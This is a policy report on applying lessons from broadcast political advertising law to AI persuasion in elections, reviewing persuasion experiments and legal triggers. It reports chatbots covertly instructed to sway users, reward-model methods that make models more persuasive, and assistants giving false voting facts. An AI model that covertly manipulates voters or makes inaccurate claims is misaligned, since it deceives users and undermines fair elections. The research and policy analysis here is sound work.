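# Lessons from broadcast political advertising law for regulating AI persuasion in elections

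## How broadcast rules worked and what AI changes

Broadcast political advertising law is the set of rules that democracies have written since the 1920s for campaign messages on radio and, later, television. The rules determine who may buy or receive airtime, when, at what price, and what the audience must be told about who paid. They vary widely by country. British candidates may not buy television time, while American candidates may buy as much as they can afford, under laws that focus on fairness between them.

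AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change how people vote or what they think of candidates and issues, whether or not anyone paid for it. It reaches voters through advertisements made with AI, text-message conversations with a campaign's chatbot, and answers from public products such as ChatGPT. Anyone drafting a rule for it will look to broadcasting, where democracies have regulated political persuasion most closely. Whether broadcasting is a good model depends on what made its rules work.

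### The tools and the reasons for them

Disclosure is the mildest tool. In the United States, a station must say who paid for a political advertisement and keep a political file, a public record of requests for and sales of political airtime. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, first required such records in 1938. According to the FCC's *Revisions to Political Programming and Record-Keeping Rules* (2022), rival candidates need the information to claim airtime of their own, and the public can use it to check on stations and find out who is behind an advertisement.

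The best-known equal access rule is also American. Equal time, which the statute calls "equal opportunities", is the duty of a station that gives or sells time to one candidate to offer the same opportunity to rivals. The FCC (2022) describes the aim as ensuring that no candidate is "unfairly given less access to the airwaves" than an opponent. Behind this lay a physical fact. Only a few stations could broadcast in one town without drowning each other out, so the government had to choose who got a frequency, and an owner with a favorite candidate could have shut the others out. (Courts later built a free speech doctrine on that scarcity.)

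The United Kingdom has banned political advertising on commercial television since Parliament created the service in 1954, and the ban now covers radio as well. Parties instead receive free airtime for party election broadcasts. Defenders of the ban argue that because television reaches nearly every home, it should not carry political messages from whoever can pay most.

Australia also has a blackout period, a time just before or during voting when the law forbids some or all campaign messages. Its radio and television stations may not run election advertisements from the end of the Wednesday before a Saturday vote until the polls close. This gives voters a pause and stops anyone from airing a new accusation too late for the other side to answer.

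The cost of airtime led to the last tool, spending limits, which cap what a candidate, party or outside group may legally spend on a campaign. Canada set limits for candidates and parties in 1974, after television had made national campaigns much more expensive. The United States addressed the same problem by controlling the price of airtime. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, a station may charge a candidate no more than its best commercial customer pays for a comparable slot. Supporters of equal time argue that it gives less wealthy candidates a cheaper channel than newspaper and magazine advertisements, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity*.

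An American station must meet several of these duties at once. The law firm Lerman Senter's *2026 Guide to Political Broadcasting Rules* (2026), written for broadcasters, lists seven, from selling reasonable amounts of time to federal candidates to keeping the political file. It also warns that the law for digital advertising is different.

### The regulators

In the United States, the FCC regulates stations and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates campaign money. The FEC enforces contribution limits, collects campaigns' spending reports and applies the rules on "paid for by" notices in federal races. Britain divides the work similarly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, licenses broadcasters and enforces the ban on political advertising, while the Electoral Commission registers parties and oversees their donations and spending.

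Brazil gives most of this to one institution, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which writes detailed election rules and also judges cases under them. *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* (Michelotti and Dourado, 2026) describes how the court became the country's main AI regulator almost by default. The court has issued rules on online campaigning in every electoral cycle since 2019 and added its first provisions on AI in 2024. For the 2026 general election it went much further and barred companies that offer AI tools from ranking or recommending candidates. Meanwhile, a general AI bill had stalled in the lower house of Congress. Michelotti and Dourado think the burden on the court is disproportionate and doubt that its judges have the technical expertise for it. Even so, the TSE can write a rule for chatbots without first deciding whether they fall under media regulation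 or campaign finance, which its American and British counterparts cannot easily do.

### Four conditions behind the broadcast rules

These tools needed certain facts about broadcasting to be true. Nobody had to write the facts into law, because radio and television supplied them.

Campaigns reached broadcast audiences through licensed stations, so regulators had a short list of companies to watch, each with a valuable license to lose. The FCC may revoke the license of a station that willfully or repeatedly denies federal candidates reasonable access. Licensing let the law impose duties on stations, but those duties did not include checking candidates' claims. An American station may not reject a candidate's advertisement for its content, even if the content is false, and the FCC does not check candidates' statements for accuracy either. Broadcast Law Blog, a site on American media regulation,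 contrasts these rules with the freedom of online platforms. Twitter at one time refused all candidate advertising, and Facebook barred new political advertisements in the week before the 2022 election. A commercial station that did either to federal candidates would have broken the law.

Stations also knew who was paying, because each sale of airtime had a buyer and an invoice. Disclosure rules made this information public. According to PocketLaw's *Section 315 candidates for public office*, the statute requires a station's public file to show whether it accepted the request for airtime, the rate, the class of time, the date and time of broadcast and the candidate concerned. Since 2002, the requirement has also covered requests from outside groups if the message concerns a political matter of national importance. Stations must also record any free time they give candidates.

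Everyone who tuned in to a broadcast received the same message, and the station logged when it aired. Equal time depends heavily on this, because a right of reply with a deadline makes sense only if there was a specific broadcast at a known time. Under the FCC's rules, a candidate has one week from a rival's first appearance to request matching time, and even a four-second appearance counts. Stations must post requests for airtime online within one business day so that rivals find out while they can still act.

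Finally, airtime was scarce and had a price. A minute sold to one candidate was unavailable to anyone else, so a regulator could measure fairness in minutes and dollars. Scarcity also made spending limits effective because each additional exposure cost money, so a cap on spending was a rough cap on the amount of persuasion.

Broadcasting never met these conditions perfectly. When the FCC updated its rules in 2021 and 2022, the firm Canal Partners Media complained that stations often refuse to comply with the political file requirements. The rules also depend on a service's license rather than its audience, so they cover broadcast stations, local cable systems and satellite services, but not national cable networks, streaming video, podcasts or social media. Most of the law's protections therefore do not apply to Americans who see campaign advertisements on streaming services, whether or not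 AI is involved.

### Three forms of AI persuasion

An AI-made advertisement is a fixed political message produced with AI and shown to many people. Several appeared in the 2026 Senate race in Texas. Deseret News (2026) describes a 40-second clip, paid for by the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, in which Senator John Cornyn, Paxton's opponent in the Republican primary, dances with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Small print disclosed the use of AI. Cornyn answered in March with an entirely AI-generated video about Paxton that had no such notice. According to Deseret News, a Republican committee's advertisement also lacked a notice. In it, the Democratic candidate James Talarico seemed to read out his own old social media posts, but the reading was synthetic content, meaning images, sound or video that someone has generated or altered with AI.

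If an advertisement like these runs on television, the old broadcast rules still work, because there is a station, a buyer, a log entry and a bill. AI changes production by letting a campaign quickly and cheaply make a rival appear to do almost anything.

A campaign chatbot is an AI system that a campaign or its supporters use to talk with voters, at present mostly by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person usually writes and sends the first text, which is short and ends in a question, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. One vendor, Convos, says its system replies within 30 seconds in any language. The software also records what each voter cares about, and the campaign uses that to shape later messages. Convos worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and on roughly 50 in the first half of 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered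 by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, uses chatbots to text voters although he is "personally pretty against AI."

The clearest case so far comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, an outside group, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided and make the case for the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. More than 1.1 million people received messages and just over 10,000 replied, slightly under one percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The texts were labeled as coming from a virtual assistant. Taylor's campaign said it could not control what outside groups did. Taylor won easily, but the race was so lopsided that the result doesn't show whether the chatbot worked.

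Here someone pays for the message, but it may be hard to tell who. Vendors told NPR that their clients are reluctant to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they do not know how voters will react. The message is also no longer the same for everyone. Campaigns have long used targeting, choosing who receives a message based on personal data. A chatbot adds personalization by changing what the message says to fit each recipient.

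The general-purpose assistant, a public AI product such as ChatGPT or Meta AI that answers voters' questions among many other things, is the least like broadcasting. The voter starts the conversation, and no campaign need be involved. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) found voters asking for help with researching their ballots and even with choosing a candidate. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. Matt Lusty, a political consultant, told Deseret News about asking ChatGPT in 2024 whom a "MAGA Republican" should vote for. It picked a candidate based on an endorsement from Donald Trump that Trump had never given. If a campaign had broadcast the same false claim, there would be a record of who said it, when, and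 who paid for it, but the only records of ChatGPT's answer were in Lusty's account and on OpenAI's servers.

The table sets each form against the four conditions.

| Condition | AI-made advertisement | Campaign chatbot | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed gatekeeper | Yes on television and radio; online, a platform with no broadcast license | No; a texting vendor and phone networks carry the messages | No license, but one identifiable company runs the product |
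| Known payer | Usually | Usually, though voters may not be able to tell who it is | Nobody pays for the answer |
| One message to everyone at a logged time | Yes on air; online, a fixed message that may go only to chosen people | No; replies differ, and the vendor holds the transcripts | No; answers differ, and the company holds any transcripts |
| Scarce and priced time | Yes on air; online, priced but plentiful | No; each extra conversation costs little | No |

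The assistant fails on every row of the table, and neither the FCC nor the FEC covers it. It has no broadcast license for the FCC to threaten, and an unprompted answer involves no campaign spending for the FEC to count. State law does not cover it either. Deseret News counted 29 states that ban political deepfakes or require a label on them, but those laws apply to fabricated images, video and voices, not to how a chatbot describes a candidate.

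Some of what the table shows should help a regulator. A few large providers (companies that offer an AI system or online platform to the public) answer most of the questions, so the regulator still has only a short list of companies to watch. Conversations also leave better records than television did, since a transcript shows exactly what the system told each voter. But the records are private. Convos offers its clients detailed reports on voters' questions and frustrations, while a rival candidate has no equivalent of the political file to consult. Both advantages disappear with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

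### How many voters use AI for election information

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Twenty-one percent had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Twelve percent had used it or planned to for finding out how to vote, and 10% for deciding whom to vote for. AP-NORC concludes that "few" adults use AI this way, which is fair as a share, but a tenth of American adults is more than 25 million people. These figures include people who only planned to use AI, so the number who had already done so must have been lower.

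Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, an earlier survey from March 2026, had similar results. It found that about 56% of adults say they never use chatbots to learn about politics. About 37% would be comfortable letting one help them choose a candidate, well above the 10% who told AP-NORC that they had done so or would. The two polls asked different questions of different samples, so the gap only suggests that this use could grow.

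It is hard to apply a rule to national percentages, so the running example here is an invented district with 500,000 voters. In the last month before the vote, one side's campaign chatbot holds 40,000 conversations there, and a general-purpose assistant answers election questions from 60,000 voters.

The assistant's figure is moderate, at 12% of the district's voters, between AP-NORC's 10% for choosing a candidate and its 21% for learning about one. The chatbot's figure of 40,000 is high by 2026 standards. At the Wisconsin reply rate, texting every voter in the district would produce about 4,500 conversations. Vector Political, another texting firm, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond, which would mean 25,000 to 50,000 responses in the district. But a response can be a single word, and the firm counted only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from two and a half million texts. So 40,000 fits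 a campaign that has committed fully to the technology, or an ordinary campaign a few years from now.

A rival candidate in this district who wants to know what voters have heard can watch a television advertisement and look up its buyer and price in the station's political file. But a vendor working for the other side holds the chatbot's 40,000 conversations. A company that works for neither candidate holds the assistant's answers to 60,000 voters, and nobody in either campaign has seen them.

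## How much AI conversation moves voters

A conversation that neither campaign can see is a problem for lawmakers if it changes votes or leaves voters with false beliefs. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly in survey experiments where they pay people to chat with an AI system and ask their opinions before and after. In these experiments, AI changes opinions more than campaign advertisements do. The effect is much smaller when people use AI as they normally do, so anyone drafting a rule has to know which of the two situations it is for.

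### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models. In each conversation, the researchers had the model argue for a position on one of 707 British political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group whom no chatbot had tried to persuade.

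The leading models of early 2025 moved people by about 10 points on this scale. Part of that effect comes from conversation itself. Reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved them about three points more. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, and the researchers estimated that even a hundredfold increase over the leading models would add only 3.2 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size.

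Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models specifically to persuade. Teaching a model to copy successful conversations made no measurable difference, but adding a reward model worked. This is a second AI model that predicts how much each possible reply will change the person's mind. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best score. This method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-weight models, which had started at 7.3 points. It also made Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Somebody with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot that no large company supervises.

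The easiest way to make a model more persuasive was to change its prompt, the written instruction it receives before the conversation begins. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. The researchers tried eight prompts, and some of the psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Across the eight prompts, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

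AI's edge over people also seems to come from how much it writes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched newer models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research, but the AI still won by 4.6 points. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it lost about four points and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Campaign chatbots that use text messages may lose much of this advantage because their messages are short.

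But prompting a chatbot to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 participants and two American policy questions, a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured how much a conversation changed the share of people who took the chatbot's side. In their second round, in November 2025, the same fact-heavy prompt raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 had often urged people to act, for example by calling their representative. Conversations with more of these appeals changed more minds, while those with more sources and numbers did not. This is only a correlation, because the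 researchers did not assign the tactics at random. Still, a legal definition of a persuasive chatbot based on its style of argument would probably be out of date by the next generation of models.

### Personal data adds little

Personalization made AI conversation only slightly more persuasive in the *Science* experiments, despite the common fear that a machine will know each voter well enough to find the one argument that works on that person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods. They put the participant's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that came with personal details such as age, gender and party, and built a reward model that used the same details. On average, personalization added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

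Smaller studies had similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages using data about the reader and could not distinguish their effect from that of generic messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from customized messages or from interaction, though the much larger *Science* samples are better evidence on interaction.

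All this concerns data that the chatbot has about a person before they start talking. A chatbot with no such data can still respond to what the voter types. If someone mentions hospital waiting times, it will talk about hospitals. A ban on the use of personal data would therefore probably not remove the three points that conversation adds to the effect of a fixed message.

### Persuasion costs accuracy

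Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, using an AI system whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Claims were less accurate in the more persuasive settings. With the fact-heavy prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, prompt, training and personalization would raise persuasion to 15.9 points on average, and to 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Such a chatbot would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average setting.

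The chatbots' false claims do not seem to make them more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. If so, a duty of accuracy would protect voters from false beliefs without making the chatbots much less persuasive. It might also restrict right-wing persuasion more, because Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, that the chatbots' facts were less reliable when they supported right-wing positions.

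### Why 3.9 points is not 3.9% of the vote

Most of this evidence is about policies, but *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on persuasion about candidates, conducted around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's summary in Nature Asia (2025). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favored her.

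The scale ran from 0 for Harris to 100 for Donald Trump. Someone who moves from 90 to 86 is still a Trump voter, while someone who moves from 52 to 48 has changed sides. An average shift of 3.9 points can mean that everybody moved a little and hardly any votes changed, or that a few people moved a long way.

The more useful measure for a drafter is whom participants said they would vote for if the election were that day. The pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's by 1.4. Lin and colleagues also found that each chatbot made its own candidate's supporters about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote, without discouraging the other side. All of these results measure what participants said they intended to do, minutes after a chat.

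Effects were larger outside the United States. In Canada, a pro-Carney chatbot added 5.0 points to Mark Carney's share of the stated vote, and a pro-Poilievre one added as much as 7.2 to Pierre Poilievre's. In Poland, people who had talked with a chatbot supporting Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 points more likely to choose him than people who had talked with one supporting his rival, Karol Nawrocki. The largest effect, though, was on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs. Among participants without an extreme opinion, those who heard the case for Yes ended 22.7 points higher on a 100-point scale of support than those who heard the case for No.

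Americans had years to make up their minds about Trump, while few people have a settled view on psychedelics. That probably explains much of the difference. It also suggests that AI persuasion could matter most in local races and ballot questions, which get the least scrutiny.

The Polish experiment also repeated the test of personalization, with a similar result. On the 100-point scale, people who had talked with one candidate's chatbot ended 9.9 points apart from those who had talked with the other's. Removing personalization reduced the gap by 1.6 points, which could be chance, but telling the models not to use facts and evidence reduced it by 7.7. The same instruction also cut the gap by more than half in Canada. Chen and colleagues caution that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general, which could account for some of the reduction.

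### Television advertising as a comparison

The effects of television advertising are small and well documented. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in weekly experiments between March and Election Day. An advertisement changed opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed the stated vote by 0.7 percentage points, a change that could have been due to chance. Attack advertisements were about as effective as positive ones, and independents were no easier to persuade than partisans.

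Experiments of this kind show people an advertisement once. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) instead used election results from 2000 to 2018, and found that advertising mattered at every level but had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?* reports the study's estimate that a campaign gains about 0.2 percentage points of the vote for every 1,000 advertisements it runs beyond its opponent's total.

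A conversation with a chatbot appears to move each person it reaches one and a half to three times as much as an advertisement does, though it also takes far more of that person's time. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on the tuition policy, chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued for the policy raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' average was 13.6 points, against 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier study. The presidential figures are 1.4 to 2.1 points for a conversation and 0.7 for an advertisement, the latter from Coppock and colleagues. The tuition video had nearly twenty times the effect of those presidential advertisements, so most of the apparent gap between AI and television comes from the choice of subject and the way of measuring.

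### Voters can ignore a chatbot

An advertisement reaches people who are waiting for their program to resume, but a chatbot needs people to reply. The participants in all these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for money. Real voters can delete the text, as about 99 in 100 did in Wisconsin. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may be the ones people are least willing to have.

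In the *Science* experiments, people kept talking well after they had earned their fee. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their debating study that, outside the laboratory, hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose assistants each week, sometimes about politics. In the same study, AI also influenced behavior, raising more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But none of this shows how often persuasion happens when nobody has arranged it.

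Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an AI assistant could covertly change voters' views. They built an assistant with most of ChatGPT's features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other users had an ordinary assistant, and some of them finished with a single chat openly meant to change their minds on the same subject.

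The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a proposal for $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have changed support by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

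Part of the reason was that the assistant had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the home page to create more opportunities. But even users who received the arguments moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, by the researchers' estimate, far less than in the open conversation. A typical hidden message included 54 words on the subject, versus 212 in the open chat. Compared with the control group, users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

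This is strong evidence against the idea that a company could quietly swing an election by slipping arguments into everyday chats. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election, though they tested a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train the model to persuade. The experiment is less relevant to voters who ask the assistant directly how to vote, because the assistant then doesn't have to find a chance to bring up politics. Such requests seem to be rare. The researchers cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, not people, so they are compatible with AP-NORC's finding that one adult in ten had used AI to choose a candidate or planned to. People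 who raise politics with a chatbot also tend to follow politics closely, and their opinions are the hardest to change.

### From conversations to votes

Suppose all 500,000 voters in the invented district vote, and the campaign chatbot has 40,000 conversations, each with a different person. The number of votes it changes is then 40,000 multiplied by the change in the share of those people who choose its candidate.

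The low assumption is that AI conversation has the smaller American effect, 1.4 points, and that 36% of it remains on election day after a month of fading. That leaves 0.5 points, or 200 votes. The high assumption is the larger Canadian effect, 7.2 points, with no fading, which gives 2,880 votes. If all those votes come from the rival, the gap between the candidates changes by twice as much.

The general-purpose assistant answers 60,000 voters. If its provider has no favorite, its answers may still change votes, but there is no reason to expect them all to go the same way. The calculation for the assistant therefore supposes that the provider wants one candidate to win. The low case uses the 1 point that Velez and colleagues found for hidden persuasion, and the high case again uses 7.2, as if the assistant openly argued for the candidate. (Their 21 points for an open conversation would give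 12,600 votes, but basic income is a subject on which few people have firm opinions, and a candidate in a contested race is not.)

| Case | Voters reached | Change in candidate's share among them | Added votes | Largest change in the district margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, low | 40,000 | 0.5 points | 200 | 0.08 points |
| Campaign chatbot, high | 40,000 | 7.2 points | 2,880 | 1.15 points |
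| Assistant with hidden bias, low | 60,000 | 1 point | 600 | 0.24 points |
| Assistant with open bias, high | 60,000 | 7.2 points | 4,320 | 1.73 points |

Even the low figures may be too high. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) quote the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who concluded that in general elections the effects of early persuasion decay by election day and late persuasion "fails reliably". The high figure for the campaign chatbot is also generous, because people who answer a campaign's text are probably more political than average and get short replies. If the rival campaign runs a similar chatbot, much of the effect cancels out. Under the high assumption, the roughly 10,000 replies in Wisconsin's court election would have produced about 720 votes statewide.

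At the rate HowStuffWorks gives for television, 1,000 extra advertisements would gain a candidate roughly 1,000 votes in this district. The campaign chatbot would therefore have the same effect as a lead of between 200 and 2,900 advertisements. An effect at the upper end would decide a race as close as Wisconsin's presidential contests of 2016 and 2020, both won by about 0.7 points, but one at the lower end would decide almost no races.

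### Which levers a rule should aim at

The number of false claims the campaign chatbot would make is much less uncertain than the number of votes it would change. At the average rate in the *Science* experiments, its 40,000 conversations would contain about 36,000 inaccurate statements. If the campaign had tuned it for maximum persuasion, the total would be about 270,000. A drafter who wants to protect voters from falsehood therefore has a solid case for an accuracy rule, even if the chatbot changes no votes.

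Two popular targets for regulation, personal data and the largest models, would leave much of the persuasion in place. Personal data accounted for about 5% of the effect in the *Science* experiments, so keeping it from the campaign chatbot would prevent roughly 140 of the 2,880 votes in the high case, though there may be good privacy reasons to do so. If a rule covered only the largest models, a campaign could switch to one trained with a tenth of the computing power and lose about 1.6 points of persuasive effect, while a reward model can add 2.3 points to an open-weight model's effect.

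Far more depends on whether someone has instructed the system to take a side, and on how many voters it talks with. A campaign chatbot exists to take a side, so a rule has to address how many voters it reaches, or what voters and rivals can find out about it. For a general-purpose assistant, a rule can target the instruction itself. As Velez and colleagues point out, hidden persuasion still has to appear in the answers. An outside auditor who asked an assistant the same election questions every week could therefore see when it began to favor a candidate.

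## Deciding which messages and companies a rule covers

An auditor who finds an assistant favoring a candidate can do little about it unless some law covers the assistant. Every broadcast rule has a trigger, a fact that brings a message or company under the rule. Some triggers depend on who is speaking, others on what the message mentions and when it airs, and others on who paid for it or what it is for. Brazil added a new kind of trigger in 2026 with a rule for companies that offer AI systems. A rule with the wrong trigger can miss most AI persuasion, or apply to charities and newspapers that nobody meant to regulate.

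### A candidate's voice or picture

The U.S. Code's *Candidates for public office* requires equal time once a station lets a "legally qualified candidate for any public office" use it. According to the FCC, people qualify once they have announced their candidacy, meet the legal requirements for the office and have a place on the ballot. Write-in candidates must instead show that they are really campaigning, for example by giving speeches or opening a headquarters. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines a "use" as "a candidate appearance (including by voice or picture)".

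The rule applies whatever the candidate talks about, so a television presenter who runs for office triggers it just by appearing on air as usual. In 1959, Congress exempted four kinds of appearance to protect news coverage: newscasts, news interviews, documentaries in which the candidate is incidental, and live coverage of news events.

A station can apply this test by checking the ballot and recognizing a face. An AI-made advertisement meets it only if it runs on a station and the candidate appears in it. Synthetic content complicates the second condition, and the regulation does not specify whether the voice or picture has to be real. Suppose a station aired Ken Paxton's synthetic clip of John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat. If that counted as Cornyn using the station, Paxton could demand equal time to answer his own advertisement. The rule does not cover campaign chatbots or general-purpose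 assistants, because they are not stations.

### A named candidate shortly before an election

Outside groups often leave the candidate they support out of their advertisements, so American law needed another test for which of these advertisements to cover. The first such test came from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court limited parts of campaign finance law to messages that expressly urge people to vote for or against someone. A footnote listed examples of such wording, including "vote for", "elect", "defeat" and "reject", which became known as "magic words".

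Groups left those words out. In 1996, an advertisement in Montana attacked the personal life of House candidate Bill Yellowtail and ended by asking viewers to call him and tell him to support family values. It never mentioned voting, so it counted as discussion of an issue. The Supreme Court cited that advertisement in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003) and called the magic-words requirement "functionally meaningless", partly because advertisers would seldom choose such words anyway.

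By then Congress had written a test that did not depend on phrasing. The current federal regulation, the eCFR's *Electioneering communication*, covers "any broadcast, cable, or satellite communication" that "refers to a clearly identified candidate for Federal office" and runs within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary. In a congressional race, the communication must also be able to reach at least 50,000 people in the district or state. A nickname, a drawing or a phrase such as "your Congressman" is enough to identify the candidate. Advertisers can check the audience in advance on the FCC's website, and they have a complete defense if it shows that the station reaches fewer than 50,000 people there.

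This works well for an AI-made television advertisement, no matter who made it or how carefully they worded it. But the regulation exempts "communications over the Internet, including electronic mail", as well as telephone communications and print, so it does not cover the same advertisement online, or campaign chatbots and assistants. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* (2026), Matthew Shapanka of the law firm Covington warns campaigns and AI developers about this kind of mismatch, describing outdated rules written for other problems.

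When an outside group texts voters about a federal race, only the old test applies, which is whether the message expressly urges a vote. FEC regulations have since broadened that test to include messages that a reasonable person could only read as urging a vote. Even so, a group can tell its chatbot never to mention voting and to discuss only the candidate's record. The chatbot might be only slightly less persuasive as a result, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive of their eight prompts was the one that focused on facts.

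Adding chatbots to the definition would make it unclear how to count the audience. In the invented district of 500,000 voters, the campaign chatbot holds 40,000 conversations, which is below the threshold of 50,000, but it is probably well over the threshold if the law counts everyone who could have received the opening text. If the law counts the audience of each message, the total is always one. The FEC's definition of a telephone bank has a similar weakness, because it covers more than 500 calls "of an identical or substantially similar nature" within 30 days, and a chatbot's conversations may all differ. A rule for chatbots therefore has to count the voters a system contacts rather than the people who receive a given message.

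The time window can also catch groups that have no interest in the election. Renaud and Woodson (2024), in *Federal Electioneering Communication Rules Apply Starting September 6*, warned nonprofits that the window could affect their radio and television lobbying advertisements if they spend $10,000 a year on them. A radio spot asking listeners to call their senator about a bill is ordinary lobbying in July but an electioneering communication in October if the senator is on the ballot.

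### Who paid, and for what purpose

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers political messages spread "by any means", so its coverage does not depend on the medium. It has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission. A message from a party, a candidate or someone acting for them can qualify unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from any source can also qualify if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behavior or legislation. In either case, it must be the kind of message that people normally pay for or that an organization produces in-house, or be part of a political advertising campaign.

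To decide whether a message was designed to influence a vote, regulators look at its content, sponsor, language, context, means, audience and objective. They may not conclude that it was designed to do so from its effect alone. So a study showing that an AI assistant's answers moved voters would not be enough to classify those answers as political advertising.

This definition covers AI-made advertisements online as well as on air. It also covers a campaign chatbot when the campaign hires a firm to run it, as Defend Our Courts hired Convos in Wisconsin. Under the regulation's preamble, in-house work is relevant only to the chapter on targeting. The labeling and record-keeping duties fall on companies that sell advertising services, so they do not apply to a party that runs its own chatbot. That gap will matter more as open-weight models make it easier for campaigns to operate without a vendor.

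It is also unclear whether the regulation covers the company that supplies the underlying model. The regulation excludes "purely ancillary services", and the preamble's examples include computer services and graphic design, provided that they have no direct influence on the advertisement's content. A model that writes every word of a chatbot's replies plainly influences their content, but it does so on the campaign's instructions. Drafters should state expressly whether a rule covers the model's supplier.

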